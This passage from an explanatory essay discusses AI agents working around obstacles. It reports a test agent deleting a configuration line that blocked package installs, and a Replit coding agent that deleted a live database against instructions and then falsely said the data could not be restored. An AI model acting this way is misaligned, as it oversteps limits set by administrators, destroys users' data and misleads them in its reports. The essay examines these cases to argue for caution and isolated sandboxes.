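In AGNI's tests, any honest way around an obstacle counts as a success, but in a live system someone may have put the obstacle there deliberately. In one task, a line in a configuration file stopped the agent from finding packages to install. In the successful run, the agent deleted the line. On a company's server, an administrator might have added that line to keep unapproved software out. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show whether an agent's behaviour is safe, and advise running such agents in isolation.

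An agent can do damage even when nobody has blocked anything. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. By the agent's account, it ran the destructive command after its queries came back empty. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, so it is uncertain whether the empty results caused the deletion. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's response included separating development databases from live ones.

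Searching for alternatives can be worthwhile in a disposable copy of a system even when it isn't in the original. Suppose trying alternatives rescues 30 percent of failing tasks, each worth 1, but one search in a thousand destroys something worth 500. On average, a search gains 0.3 from rescued tasks and loses 0.5 from accidents, so the agent should stop and ask for help. In a disposable copy, the same accident does almost no harm, so the agent can search freely there before it touches the original.
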